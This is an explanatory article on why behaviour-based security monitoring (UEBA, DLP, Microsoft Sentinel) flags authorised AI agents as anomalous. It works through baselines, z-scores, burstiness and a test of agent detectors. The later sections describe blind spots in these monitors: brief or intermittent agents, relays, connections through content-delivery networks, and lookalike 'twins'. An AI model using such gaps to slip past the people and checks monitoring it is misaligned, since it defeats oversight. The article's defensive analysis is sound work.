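# Why anomaly detection based on learned behaviour misjudges authorised AI agents

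## How does a security system learn what is normal?

Anomaly detection is a way to find intruders and data thieves without knowing in advance what they will do. A security system records how each person, account and machine usually behaves, and raises an alert when new activity differs enough from that record. Organisations use it mainly against outsiders who have stolen a password and employees who copy files before leaving for another job. Both have valid credentials, so checking credentials alone doesn't stop them.

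Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent to find every mention of one supplier in the company's project archive. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions in a loop and tools carry them out. Here, the model uses tools to list folders and open files until it has the answer. The agent works under the engineer's own login. In ten minutes it reads 4,000 files, all of which the engineer has permission to read, and then stops. The engineer usually opens about 40 files a day, so the monitoring system flags the account for suspected data theft.

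That system measured the activity correctly, and the activity was unusual. The alert is still a false positive, meaning that legitimate activity triggered it. The access was authorised because the organisation's permissions and policy allowed it for the task in hand. A valid credential alone does not make access authorised, since a thief with the engineer's password could read the same 4,000 files.

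### What the different detectors look at

Several kinds of product might have raised that alert, and they go wrong for different reasons.

Data loss prevention (DLP) systems detect sensitive data leaving an organisation and respond with anything from a pop-up warning to blocking the transfer. The classic kind inspects content. Microsoft's documentation for its Purview data-security products describes a search for keywords and text patterns, an internal validation step, and a second search for supporting evidence near the first match. Some policies add machine-learning classifiers, which also assess the content. A typical rule is triggered when someone emails 95 social security numbers outside the company. The sender's history and working speed don't affect the result. The engineer's agent could trigger such a rule only if the files held sensitive data and the text went somewhere the policy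 covers. That can easily happen, since many agents send what they read to a model hosted elsewhere, and Purview policies can cover web traffic to services such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

Other DLP and insider-risk systems score behaviour. In Microsoft's example for its Insider Risk Management product, 10 SharePoint events in a day tend to produce a low-severity alert, 20 a medium one and 30 a high one. An agent that reads 4,000 files in ten minutes reads 30 in under five seconds. These thresholds are fixed and the same for everybody, but an administrator can instead set the system to react when activity is above the user's own usual level for the day. Another test adds up a user's apparent exfiltration over 30 days and compares it with the norms of the organisation or of similar employees. Scoring starts only after a triggering event, such as a resignation date from the personnel system or a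 serious DLP alert, so the engineer's burst of reading might go unscored if nothing had put the account in scope.

User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) systems learn the usual activity of people, accounts and machines and score departures from it, whether or not any data seems to be leaving. The research firm Gartner coined the term in 2015, according to Cloudflare's *What is UEBA?*, which gives the example of an employee who logs into email from San Francisco at eight each morning but one day, a few hours after logging in, accesses a customer database from London and downloads large amounts of proprietary information.

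Endpoint detection is software on a laptop or server that flags suspicious processes, commands and connections. Much of it consists of fixed rules that a specialist writes once for every machine, such as raising an alert whenever a word processor starts a command shell. Cloudflare points out that endpoint products can also learn from behaviour, so the term "endpoint detection" does not identify the method used. A fixed rule fires on the thousandth occurrence exactly as it did on the first, whatever the account's history, so a count of fixed-rule alerts on AI agents is weak evidence of how a learned baseline would have treated the same agents.

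Companies seldom run these systems in isolation. UEBA uses DLP violations as one of its data sources. Microsoft's insider-risk scoring accepts high-severity DLP alerts from email, SharePoint and OneDrive, but not from endpoint DLP, Teams or Copilot. It also accepts alerts from Microsoft's endpoint product.

In Microsoft's *Help dynamically mitigate risks with Adaptive Protection*, a user's or agent's behaviour sets a risk level, which determines which data loss prevention (DLP) and sign-in restrictions apply. The quick setup blocks sharing for accounts at the "Elevated" level and only audits the rest, although its DLP policies start in a test mode that blocks nobody. A level lasts seven days by default unless an analyst dismisses the alert behind it, so once an administrator has turned on blocking, a misjudgement of behaviour can block an account's transfers for a week. One burst of activity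 does not always raise an account to the Elevated level. Microsoft counts ten severe downloads from a SharePoint site in one day as a single "insight", and in its example the Elevated level requires two more insights.

### From log entries to an alert

A security system keeps a statistical record of each entity's past activity, called a baseline, and compares new activity against it. An entity may be a person, a software account, a laptop or a network address.

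Every sign-in, file access or administrative command creates a log entry with an account, an action, a target, a source address and a time. The system uses these entries to compute features, the quantities it will compare, such as how many files an account opened in a day, the hours it was active, where it sent data, and which folders and applications it touched. Nearly all of these features describe only observable activity. A log entry can record that the engineer's account opened a drawing at 14:02 from a familiar laptop, but it normally has no field for why.

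The next setting is the look-back period, which is how much past activity the system uses to define normal. A short period lets the system adapt quickly when somebody changes jobs, but it soon drops anything that person does only once a quarter. A long period keeps those quarterly tasks but makes the system slower to adapt. The system then compares new activity with the entity's own history and, in most products, with that of its peers. Microsoft illustrates the value of peer comparison with a salesperson who emails outsiders far more than the company average but no more than other people in sales.

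The comparisons come down to two basic tests. The novelty test asks whether this entity has ever been seen with this value before. If H(e, w) is the set of values, say countries, that appear in the events of entity e over the past w days, then for a new value v:

novel(e, v) = 1 if v is not in H(e, w), and 0 otherwise

A 2026 post on Microsoft's security blog gives an example query. For each identity in Amazon's cloud, the query lists every country it signed in from over the previous 14 days, then flags any sign-in in the last hour from a country not on that list. If an employee in Leeds signs in from Lisbon for the first time, the query flags the sign-in, but it doesn't flag another from the same hotel the next morning. It also flags an employee who returns to Lisbon after two months, which it would not do with a 90-day window. If an identity has no history, the query treats every country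 as new, which is relevant to software accounts.

The volume test handles quantities. It usually rests on the z-score, the distance of a value from the mean, counted in standard deviations:

z = (x − μ) / σ

where x is today's count, μ the mean over the look-back period and σ the standard deviation, a measure of how much the count usually varies. Say the engineer opened 30, 42, 35, 50, 38, 44, 29, 47, 41 and 44 files on the last ten working days. The mean is 40 and the standard deviation about 7. A busy day with 61 files has a z-score of 3, which is a common place to draw the line. If daily counts followed the normal bell curve, a day that high would turn up by chance about once in 740. Real file counts have a longer tail than that, so false alarms come more often. The day of the agent's search, with 4,000 files, has a z-score above 560. (If that day then enters the history, it also inflates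 the standard deviation for the days that follow.)

A production system runs dozens of these tests at once and combines the results into a score, using anything from a weighted sum to a trained model. Activity that scores above a threshold triggers an alert. In Microsoft's example, the alert for an abnormally large data transfer goes to the security operations centre, where analysts decide from the context whether to investigate further.

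### The settings in Microsoft Sentinel

Microsoft Sentinel, a cloud service that gathers an organisation's logs and alerts in one place, is a useful real example because Microsoft publishes many of its settings. According to Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)*, Sentinel profiles users, hosts, network addresses and applications, and compares each action with the user's own history and the behaviour of peers and the whole organisation.

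Sentinel chooses a user's peers based on shared security groups and mailing lists, among other factors, and stores the 20 closest. Small groups count for more. Microsoft says the weighting uses TF-IDF, a formula from text search. In its textbook form, TF-IDF weights a group by log(N/n), where N is the number of people in the organisation and n is the number in the group. In a company of 1,000, a mailing list with ten members has a weight of about 4.6, and the all-staff list has a weight of zero.

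Sentinel does not keep one fixed picture of each user. It compiles the baseline afresh each time it needs one, as Microsoft's reference page explains, and each kind of comparison has its own look-back period. Microsoft lists these periods, in days:

| Feature | First time for this user | Uncommon for this user | Uncommon among peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action performed | 180 | 10 | 180 |
| Application used | 180 | 10 | 180 |
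| Resource accessed | 180 | 10 | 180 |
| Country | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| Device used to connect | 30 | 10 | 180 |
| Browser | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Internet provider | 30 | 10 | 30 |

The ten-day column is short enough that ordinary habits can count as uncommon. When an accountant closes the books on the last day of every month, the action is uncommon each time by that measure, though it isn't new by the 180-day one. A separate volume flag, with a seven-day look-back, marks a user who performs "a burst of similar operations within the same provider", a description that would also fit the engineer's agent.

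Two scores accompany these flags. An "investigation priority" from 0 to 10 reflects how improbable the activity is for that user, given what the system has learned about the user and their peers. Microsoft defines a separate anomaly score, from 0 to 1, as the degree of deviation from expected behaviour, so neither score is the probability of an attack.

Alongside the entity baselines, Sentinel has rules that learn from a particular type of event, usually over 7 to 21 days. One trains on 14 days of records from a remote-access service and looks for accounts with unusually large downloads in the past day. The closest match to the engineer's case, though, is an entity-based detector for Amazon's S3 file storage. It compares the volume and frequency of transfers and the number of objects touched with past norms, and it treats first-time bulk access as a warning sign.

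Whether any of this would detect the 4,000 reads depends on where the files are stored. Sentinel's behaviour analytics covers only selected data sources, and only selected actions within them. Microsoft states that Sentinel builds a separate baseline for each source, so an employee who works in two clouds has two unconnected histories. A new deployment needs 7 to 14 days of steady data before its baselines are of much use.

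In its blog post, Microsoft advises analysts to use the scores to rank what to look at first, not as the sole trigger for an alert. It also recommends requiring several flags at once, such as a connection from a country that is new to the user and uncommon in the organisation, through an internet provider the organisation has never used. Legitimate automation is first on its list of common false positives. Microsoft's *Tutorial* on investigating incidents describes an older kind, involving a human user. The user signs in from New York and London within the same hour, and the system records impossible travel. The cause is a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else.

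### The premise behind the method

Dorothy Denning set out the reasoning behind these products in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She assumed that misuse of a computer shows up in its audit records as abnormal use. In her model, every action by a subject, such as a user, on an object, such as a file or program, leaves a record. A profile summarises how a given subject normally uses a given object. The system checks new records against the profiles and reports those that do not fit.

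Denning's statistical tests included the mean and standard deviation. She noted that, by Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of a value more than d standard deviations from the mean is at most 1/d² for any distribution with a finite mean and variance. For d = 4, that is 6.25 per cent. The bound is loose, and it limits how often chance variation will trigger the alarm but doesn't identify who is behind the activity when it does. One of Denning's examples of misuse is a legitimate user who retrieves more records than usual while trying to piece together protected facts from a database. The engineer's agent looks much the same in the logs.

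Anomaly detection assumes that misuse looks abnormal. A detector has to infer the reverse, that abnormal behaviour is misuse, and this is safe only where legitimate users rarely do very abnormal things. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made the classic objection in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), which examined why anomaly detection was so rare in working networks after some two decades of research. One reason they gave was that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to what it has already seen than at making sense of things it has not. Another was the "semantic gap" between a detector's report that something is abnormal and the operator's need to know whether it is an attack. Closing that gap requires knowing what the site's own policy permits.

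Sommer and Paxson were writing about network traffic, which varies far more than one office employee's working day, so their complaint about variability applies only partly to user baselines. The semantic gap applies fully, and Microsoft acknowledges it when it says of its own learned rules that anomalies "don't necessarily indicate malicious or even suspicious behavior by themselves". An organisation can often tolerate this with human staff, because few people read a hundred times as many files one day as they did the day before. An agent can do so whenever someone gives it a large enough task.

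### How an agent gets its access

How an agent signs in determines which baseline its activity is counted in, and sign-in methods vary. NIST, the US standards agency, asked industry about this in a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), and has since released a summary of the comments. The project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, describes the appeal of agents as autonomous decision-making at scale with limited human supervision, and gives deploying code to production as an example.

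In the simplest arrangement, which the engineer uses, the agent runs in the user's session under the user's login. The logs then record everything the agent does as the user's activity, and what it reads becomes part of a baseline built from a person working at human speed. The agent may leave other traces on the laptop, such as its process name, but a detector that monitors only the account cannot distinguish the agent from the user.

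An agent may instead hold a delegated token, a credential that lets an application act on a user's behalf, normally within set permissions and for a limited time. The identity provider issues the token after the user approves the application. Log entries for the token can identify both the user and the application, which allows a detector to keep a separate history for each. A detector that groups events by user alone will still mix the agent's activity with the user's.

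In the third arrangement, the agent has its own account. This is a non-human identity, a general term for an account, token or key that software uses in place of a person. Microsoft's cloud has two common types, service principals and managed identities, and Microsoft lists sign-ins by both among the activity that Sentinel checks for anomalies. A separate account keeps the agent's activity out of the engineer's baseline, but the agent's own baseline starts empty, and only testing can show whether it works any better. Sentinel is also likely to have little basis for comparing the agent with its peers, since software accounts belong to few mailing lists. For activity in Amazon's cloud, Microsoft notes that Sentinel computes anomalies for every type of identity but displays them on its account pages only for those with a user-style sign-in name, which many software accounts lack. To see the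 rest, an analyst has to query the underlying table.

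## What in an agent's activity upsets a baseline?

No matter how an agent signs in, the detector applies features and thresholds designed for office workers. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, a 2026 opinion piece by Findlay Whitelaw of the security company Exabeam, lists the habits that made human baselines useful: predictable hours, a consistent set of applications, familiar locations and work that fitted the person's role. An agent can depart from all of these while doing exactly what someone asked. For example, it may work at 3 am or use dozens of services within seconds.

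Whitelaw argues from experience, without data. Measurements of real agent workloads appeared during 2026, mostly from engineers planning server capacity. None of those studies ran its data through a security product, so it is still an inference that the unusual activity causes false positives. That inference applies to UEBA and to DLP and insider-risk products that score behaviour, not to DLP rules that only inspect content.

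| Cause | Assumption it breaks | What researchers have measured | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursts | Activity comes at a human pace | Gaps between model calls, length of tool calls | How often bursts trigger alerts |
| Volume | One day's total resembles another's | Tool calls per session and per prompt | Files read per account per day |
| Mixed identity | One account means one actor | Little; vendors describe shared logins | The effect on baselines |
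| No history | The entity has existed long enough to have habits | Length of sessions and tasks | Lifetime of agent accounts |
| Change | Habits shift slowly | Actions per task under different models and settings | The size of the shift in company logs |
| No clear peer group | Similar entities behave alike | Differences between coding agents | The effect on peer comparisons |

### Bursts

A burst is a short period of intense activity between long quiet periods. Goh and Barabási (2008), in *Burstiness and Memory in Complex Systems*, set out to put a number on this idea, using the gaps between successive events. The common form of their measure, as *Computational Human Dynamics* (2019) gives it, is:

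B = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ)

where μ is the mean gap and σ the standard deviation of the gaps. A perfectly regular series has σ = 0 and B = −1. Events that occur at random, at a constant average rate, have σ = μ and B = 0. As the gaps become extremely uneven, B approaches 1.

Take an agent whose next action follows after one second 95 per cent of the time and after one hour the other 5 per cent. In seconds:

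μ = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 3,600 = 180.95

σ = √(0.95 × 1² + 0.05 × 3,600² − 180.95²) ≈ 784.4

B = (784.4 − 180.95) / (784.4 + 180.95) ≈ 0.63

On average, this agent performs 20 actions in about 20 seconds and then does nothing for an hour. Its hourly total of about 20 could easily be a person's, but a per-minute count jumps to 20 and then stays at zero for an hour, while the long-run average is one action every three minutes. Whether the activity looks abnormal depends partly on the time window the designer chose.

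Human activity is bursty too. Goh and Barabási found high burstiness in people's emails, phone calls, printing and library loans. B also cannot separate an agent from a person, because it does not depend on the scale of the gaps. If every gap in the example were a hundred times longer, so that actions came 100 seconds or 100 hours apart, B would still be 0.63. Agents and people differ in the scale and timing of their gaps, since a person needs time to read and type between actions and an agent often needs a second or less. *Measuring burstiness for finite event sequences* (2016) points out that B is also distorted in short sequences. With n gaps, σ/μ cannot exceed √(n − 1), so an agent session with only six actions, and thus five gaps, cannot have a B above 0.33, however uneven the gaps are.

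The closest measured match to the worked example comes from Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026), who analysed more than 121 million model calls from Microsoft's workplace AI products in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*. In Deep Research, an agent that answers a request through repeated model calls and searches, the median gap between model calls was 7.5 seconds while the agent worked on a request and 125 seconds when it was waiting for the user's next one. The waits for users made up 7 per cent of the gaps but 92.6 per cent of the idle time. Enterprise Chat, the least agent-like of the products, had similar medians of 4.6 and 146.5 seconds. The two products differed more in the number of model calls per user request, which averaged 9.4 in Deep Research and 2.5 in Enterprise Chat. A file server would not log any of these model calls, and a single call may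 lead to many file reads or none.

Tool calls are closer to what a security system records. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,265 sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex from the daily work of 43 developers. The median tool call took 0.3 seconds and the median wait for a human 1.4 minutes. Waiting for humans took up 92.3 per cent of all session time, although a few sessions left open for days account for much of that. With each wait capped at an hour, the share falls to 64.3 per cent. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a day of production records covering 35,037 coding-agent sessions. The median session was active for 20 per cent of its lifetime, and most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes, though some ran overnight.

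The long pauses thus come largely from the people involved. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) explains that, between these pauses, the program running the agent sends each request as soon as it has processed the last response, so the speed of the tools sets the pace. An agent that never waits for a person might have far fewer quiet periods, but its continuous activity could still upset a baseline learned from people.

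### Volume

Suppose the engineer still averages 40 files a day but has more variable work than before, with a standard deviation of 15. A day on which the agent reads 4,000 files then has a z-score of:

z = (4,000 − 40) / 15 = 264

An alert threshold of three standard deviations corresponds to 85 files, which the agent reads in about 13 seconds. Raising the threshold to ten standard deviations delays the alert by 16 seconds. A logarithmic scale suits long-tailed counts better, but even on that scale the agent's daily count is about 13 standard deviations above the mean.

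The volume test worked for people partly because reading speed limited how much a legitimate user would open in a day. The engineer always had permission to open all 4,000 files. When an agent does the reading, human reading speed no longer limits the volume, even though the permissions haven't changed.

The figure of 4,000 files is invented, and the workload studies do not count files per account per day. Their tool-call counts suggest that a typical session is much smaller. Zhu and colleagues found a median of 25 tool calls per session, which would hardly stand out beside 40 files a day. However, one session in ten had at least 176 calls, and one in a hundred had at least 1,438. Tool calls are also only a rough measure of file reads, because a call may edit a file or run a test, while a single search command can read a whole directory.

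Other studies compare the agent's activity with the number of human instructions. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of almost 18,000 coding sessions whose developers had agreed to logging, contains 2 million tool calls and 229,000 user prompts, or about nine calls per prompt. In the coding sessions behind *CacheWise* (2026), model requests that followed a completed tool call were, at the median, 20 times as frequent as those a user initiated. Neither ratio measures how much activity a person would have generated doing the same job by hand.

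Obsidian Security states that agents move 16 times more data than human users. This is weak evidence, because the company sells security controls for agents and drew the figure from work with its own customers. If file counts followed the same ratio, the engineer's 40 files would become 640, with a z-score of 40. That increase is far smaller than the one in the worked example, but it would still trigger the alert.

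### Two actors, one account

When the agent uses the engineer's login, a single baseline describes both of them. Suppose the account opens 40 files on nine working days out of ten and 4,000 on the tenth, when the agent runs. The mean is 436 files a day, a total that the account never comes close to on any actual day. (Those large days also widen the range that counts as normal, which can help an attacker.)

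Other features become mixed in the same way. An overnight task adds 3 am to the engineer's working hours. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, a report on a vendor's survey, that an agent may also use a system that the person who assigned the task never uses directly. In a product such as Sentinel, that could count as the user's first access to the application. If the agent runs in a data centre abroad while its user works in Leeds, sign-ins from both places could produce the same "impossible travel" alert as a VPN. These effects follow from how the tests work, but the workload studies did not measure them.

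Evidence on how often agents share human accounts is also thin. *AI Agents Are Still Logging In as Humans*, a blog post by the vendor Kiteworks, cites Okta researcher Fei Liu as saying that organisations still authorise agents by default through service accounts, fixed API keys and shared human logins.

A laptop can hold more evidence than the account log. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes agents that run with their user's privileges and often appear as a tree of processes, in which the agent program starts helper programs that start shells and browsers. Endpoint detection can record that tree, so an investigator may be able to trace a command back to the agent. This does not work for every action, because some agents edit files or send web requests from inside their own process without starting a shell.

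### No history

Giving the agent its own account stops the mixing, but the new baseline starts empty. The volume test cannot calculate a standard deviation from a single day, and its early estimates are poor. If daily counts follow a bell curve, the typical relative error in the estimated standard deviation after n days is roughly:

1 / √(2(n − 1))

That is 50 per cent after three days and 24 per cent after ten. Ten days is within the 7 to 14 that Sentinel needs.

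An agent created for one job may finish long before 14 days have passed. That is nearly 4,000 times as long as the median session Zhu and colleagues recorded, which lasted 5.1 minutes. In *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a general-purpose agent platform for two weeks. The median task there lasted 21.1 seconds if a user had started it and 7.6 seconds if automation had.

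One account can cover many sessions or tasks, though. A developer can run hundreds of sessions under one login, and a company can run many short-lived agents under one service account. The account then builds up a history, but that history combines many different jobs. If each job had its own identity, the short sessions would leave too little time to learn a baseline. These studies do not show how often organisations create identities that way.

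Brief activity is also hard to attribute. In an example Pogorelec reports from a software company's security chief, an AI agent is active for 30 seconds on a virtual machine. The security team may have a record of the network traffic and still be unable to tell which agent generated it, particularly if another process created the agent for a single job. Canale and Soulis measured a related problem with an endpoint detector that takes periodic snapshots. It missed very short-lived agents and caught an intermittent one in about a third of scans. The detector identifies AI software and the services that software contacts, and has no learned baseline. The test also used synthetic agents on a single workstation, so the result mainly shows how easily periodic scans miss brief activity.

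People can also lack a usable history. In another of Pogorelec's examples, an authorised user of a healthcare organisation's systems signs in several times over three months, then stays away for six months or a year. When that person returns, even a 180-day record may be empty. New employees have the same problem, but a company usually hires people far less often than it could create agents.

### Change

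A baseline is useful only while present behaviour resembles past behaviour. An administrator can give an agent a new model, prompt or set of tools overnight, whereas a person may keep the same duties for years.

Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, measured the effect of some of these changes. They classified the actions in 143,209 runs of coding agents on benchmark tasks by type, such as searching, reading, editing and testing. On a common set of 110 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 31.3 actions at its lowest reasoning-effort setting and 54.4 at its highest, an increase of 74 per cent. Replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.6 Sol cut the average from 24.4 actions to 12.8.

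The type of action also changed between model versions. Claude Opus 4.6 used a form of the Unix command "sed" that prints selected lines of a file for 6.9 per cent of its file reads. The next version, Opus 4.7, used it for 58.8 per cent. The harness, the software that runs the model in a loop and supplies its tools, had a larger effect. Opus 4.7 used a built-in file reader for 5.5 per cent of its reads in a generic harness and 90.5 per cent in Claude Code. A shell command normally starts a new process, while a built-in reader need not. A learned baseline of processes could therefore show a change of harness as a change in the user's behaviour, even if the agent opened the same files.

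A new task can have a similar effect even if the software stays the same. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Claude Code handled six categories of request. The model accounted for up to 90 per cent of the running time in some categories, and tools accounted for up to 84 per cent in others. Tool-heavy requests would do more of their work where a security system might log it.

Evidence suggests that an agent can behave consistently until somebody changes its configuration. Badertdinov and Golubev profiled 111 configurations using eight features, such as the share of actions spent reading files, and did so separately for two groups of code repositories. Matching profiles across the groups identified the right configuration 85.1 per cent of the time, against 0.9 per cent by chance, although differences in the tasks that each configuration had received may have made this easier. When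 a configuration does change, a 14-day baseline mixes old and new behaviour for two weeks.

Usage can also shift on a larger scale. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of sessions with GitHub's cloud coding agent, shows usage falling from a peak of about 3,000 sessions a day in early April 2026 to about 840 by September. A 180-day record compiled at the end of September would go back almost to that peak.

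### No clear peer group

When an entity has little history, a UEBA product can rely more on comparisons with its peers, but an agent has no obvious peers. They might be agents with the same model, the same owner or the same kind of task, and each choice gives a different baseline.

Two agents can behave differently even when they use the same harness and are equally good at the work. Badertdinov and Golubev compared 60 pairs of agents that shared a harness, used different models and solved almost the same proportion of tasks. Every pair differed on at least two of six measures of how they worked, including the number of actions and the share spent exploring. Two halves of the same agent's repeated runs differed that much in only 6.4 per cent of comparisons.

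Even a large peer group may provide a poor standard, because activity can vary widely between sessions. Across the 948,400 sessions that Zheng and colleagues studied, the median session made two model requests, but one in a hundred made about 250 or more, or 125 times the median. The sample contained nearly 700 such sessions a day. The busiest 5 per cent of sessions accounted for 56.1 per cent of all requests.

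### Why a backup is easier to model

Software accounts existed long before AI agents, and some are very predictable. Suppose a backup starts at 2 am every night and the interval between starts has a standard deviation of five minutes. In minutes, its burstiness is:

B = (5 − 1,440) / (5 + 1,440) ≈ −0.99

If the backup copies an average of 50,000 files a night with a standard deviation of 500, a normal night involves more than ten times as many files as the engineer's agent read. That triggers no alert against the backup's own baseline, but a night with 52,000 files has a z-score of 4 and does trigger one. The source and destination also stay the same, so a transfer to a new address stands out. A backup can still resemble data theft in other respects, and *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) includes nightly backups among the harmless look-alikes in a simulation.

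An agent started on demand runs when somebody needs it and works on whatever that person asks about. The model chooses many of the steps along the way, whereas a programmer fixes a backup job's steps in advance. The agent's timing, targets and volume of activity can therefore differ from one request to the next.

Zheng and colleagues' data show part of this contrast among agents themselves. Tasks started by users followed the working day. The median gap between starts in the same session was 82 seconds, but the longest 1 per cent of gaps exceeded eight hours. Tasks started by automation were spread more evenly over the day. Many of them recurred, and 88.3 per cent of the recurring tasks belonged to groups with a typical interval of 30 minutes or less. Automated tasks also varied less in size, with a 99th percentile of 16 model requests, compared with 39 for tasks started by users. But a timer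 does not determine everything an agent does. The median automated task made only two requests, so the largest 1 per cent were at least eight times that size.

The proportion of predictable work depends on the platform. Automation started 35.8 per cent of the tasks that Zheng and colleagues studied. In *AgentLogs*, by contrast, developers commonly started sessions by mentioning the agent in a comment (29.5 per cent), assigning it an issue (18.0 per cent) or entering a prompt (15.9 per cent). Scheduled runs and other rare triggers together accounted for 0.1 per cent of sessions. For agents used in that way, a baseline of start times would mostly describe when developers asked for help.

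## Can behaviour alone separate an authorised agent from other activity?

A better-designed baseline might handle some of these problems. A vendor could count files per minute as well as per day, or keep separate histories for separate tasks. How much these changes can help depends on how much one can tell from a record of activity about who is acting and why. A short argument by Canale and Soulis about pairs of programs that behave alike answers part of that question.

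### Behavioural twins

The argument describes the observable footprint of a running program p as a pair:

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

Here β is the program's behaviour and ι is its identity. Identity covers every string that names a particular product or service, such as a publisher, a package, a host name or an address range. Behaviour covers everything else an observer can record, including the shape of the process tree, file activity, and the number, timing and volume of network connections. Names of generic components such as python.exe count as behaviour because they indicate the kind of program running but not the specific product.

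Two programs a and b are behavioural twins if they behave the same way, β(a) = β(b), but are different kinds of program, ι(a) ≠ ι(b). For example, an agent might keep a connection open to a model provider and pass commands to a shell. If a programmer replaces the provider with an online package index and leaves the rest of the script unchanged, the result is ordinary automation with the same process tree, connection pattern and commands.

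A detector f that uses only behaviour can be written as f(p) = g(β(p)) for some function g. Twins a and b have the same behaviour, β(a) = β(b), so f(a) = f(b). The detector therefore either flags both programs, making the automation script a false positive, or flags neither and misses the agent. More training data may produce a different g, but any g has the same limitation. A detector that decides partly at random flags each twin with the same probability.

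Canale and Soulis call this result trivial. Its practical importance depends on how common twins are. Exact twins are probably rare unless somebody builds them on purpose, but near twins are common on a developer's computer. For example, the command "npm install" downloads packages over an encrypted connection and runs their installation scripts in a shell, much as an agent might.

Activity that closely resembles an authorised agent's still differs from it in timing and volume, and a detector might be able to use those differences. A language model usually sends its answer in small pieces as it generates them, which gives the traffic a recognisable pattern, and an agent's next command tends to follow the end of a response. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes a method that infers which agent service someone is using from traffic patterns alone. Canale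 and Soulis report that its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.866. Richer features can therefore separate some programs that look the same under simple rules.

UEBA products also use more than behaviour by this definition. They use an account's name to select its baseline, and names and addresses to test for a new country or destination. A nightly backup and an agent could read the same files at the same speed and still receive different scores, because each has its own account and history. The argument therefore applies to UEBA most directly when two activities share an account.

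### The test on one workstation

Canale and Soulis tested two simple behavioural rules on a Windows 11 workstation, using 12 synthetic agents they wrote in Python, Node.js and PowerShell. A typical agent contacted a real model provider every five seconds with an invalid key and passed a harmless command to a shell each time, so no model chose any of the actions. They also included three AI components that were not agents by themselves, such as a script that called a model but had no tools.

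Three of the nine benign workloads were exact twins of the agents, except that they contacted two package indexes and a Microsoft service instead of model providers. Five were developer tasks, such as downloading packages and building software. The last was a loop of version-control commands that had inherited a setting used to direct software to a model provider.

One behavioural rule flagged any language runtime, such as Python, that had an encrypted web connection and had started a shell. The other flagged any process that did both. The researchers compared these rules with a search for the file names of known AI products and with their own program, Agent Detector. Agent Detector also looks for shells, but first tries to identify the remote service, either from addresses that belong to a single provider or from the computer's cache of recently looked-up names.

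Each program had eight seconds to settle, followed by 24 seconds of observation. The researchers repeated the whole test five times with standard user rights and five times with administrator rights. With standard rights, the majority results were:

| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | Twins flagged (of 3) | All benign workloads flagged (of 9) | AI components flagged (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
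| Product file names | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behavioural rule for runtimes | 9 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Behavioural rule for any process | 10 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The fourth false positive for both rules was "npm install". Both also missed two agents, one that used a model on the same computer and one that controlled a browser without a shell. The runtime rule missed a third, whose runtime had an unfamiliar file name. Both rules are fixed endpoint rules, so the figures do not measure how a learned baseline or a DLP system would perform.

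The runtime rule's precision depends heavily on the number of twins. The rule flagged 13 programs, of which nine were agents, for a precision of 69 per cent. Without the three twins, its precision would have been 90 per cent. The researchers chose how many twins to include, so neither figure estimates how often the rule would be wrong in a company.

Agent Detector's perfect majority score also leaves out some misses. With standard rights, it missed two agents, the one that contacted OpenAI and an intermittent one, in two of the five runs each. With administrator rights, it missed the intermittent agent every time. That agent closed its connection five seconds after each call, so the connection was open during only 18 of the 40 random scans used for the one-in-three figure mentioned earlier.

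The OpenAI misses occurred because OpenAI is one of several providers that use content-delivery networks, whose servers also handle unrelated websites. An address alone therefore does not identify the service, and Agent Detector also needs the computer's record of recent name look-ups, which soon expires. In a further test, agents kept connections open to four such providers for six minutes. Agent Detector could not identify any of the connections after 295 seconds, and in one repetition it never identified the OpenAI connection. It normally scans once an hour, so it would usually miss such a long-lived connection.

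It also missed an agent that reached its model through an unlisted relay, a server that forwards requests to a provider. The behavioural rules flagged that agent, but they would also flag a benign agent that behaved the same way.

The researchers had corrected Agent Detector after earlier runs in which it flagged the version-control loop and missed four agents on shared networks, so those five programs were no longer independent tests. The researchers warn that the test is too small to rank the detectors. The 95 per cent confidence interval for precision runs from 74 to 100 per cent for Agent Detector and from 39 to 91 per cent for the runtime rule. The test does show that these two rules cannot separate an agent from its twin, and that the identity of the remote service can.

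### One credential, two users

Agent Detector detects whether a program is an AI agent. It can then check the program against a list of approved tools, but an approved tool can still do something nobody authorised. For the engineer's alert, it is more relevant to compare an authorised agent with an intruder who has the same credential. Canale and Soulis did not test that comparison, so extending their argument to it is an inference.

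Suppose a thief took control of the engineer's laptop and used the same agent to look for designs to sell, and the agent opened the same 4,000 files in the same order as in the supplier search. The account, program, laptop, network address and timing would all match in the log, so identity could not separate the two sessions either. Any detector that relies on those records would have to give both sessions the same score, as would a learned baseline with the same history before each session.

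Such a match requires much more than a stolen password. A thief who signs in from another computer usually leaves a different address or device name, and one who wants different information opens different files. The extension shows that two activities with opposite purposes can leave the same record, but it does not estimate how often they do.

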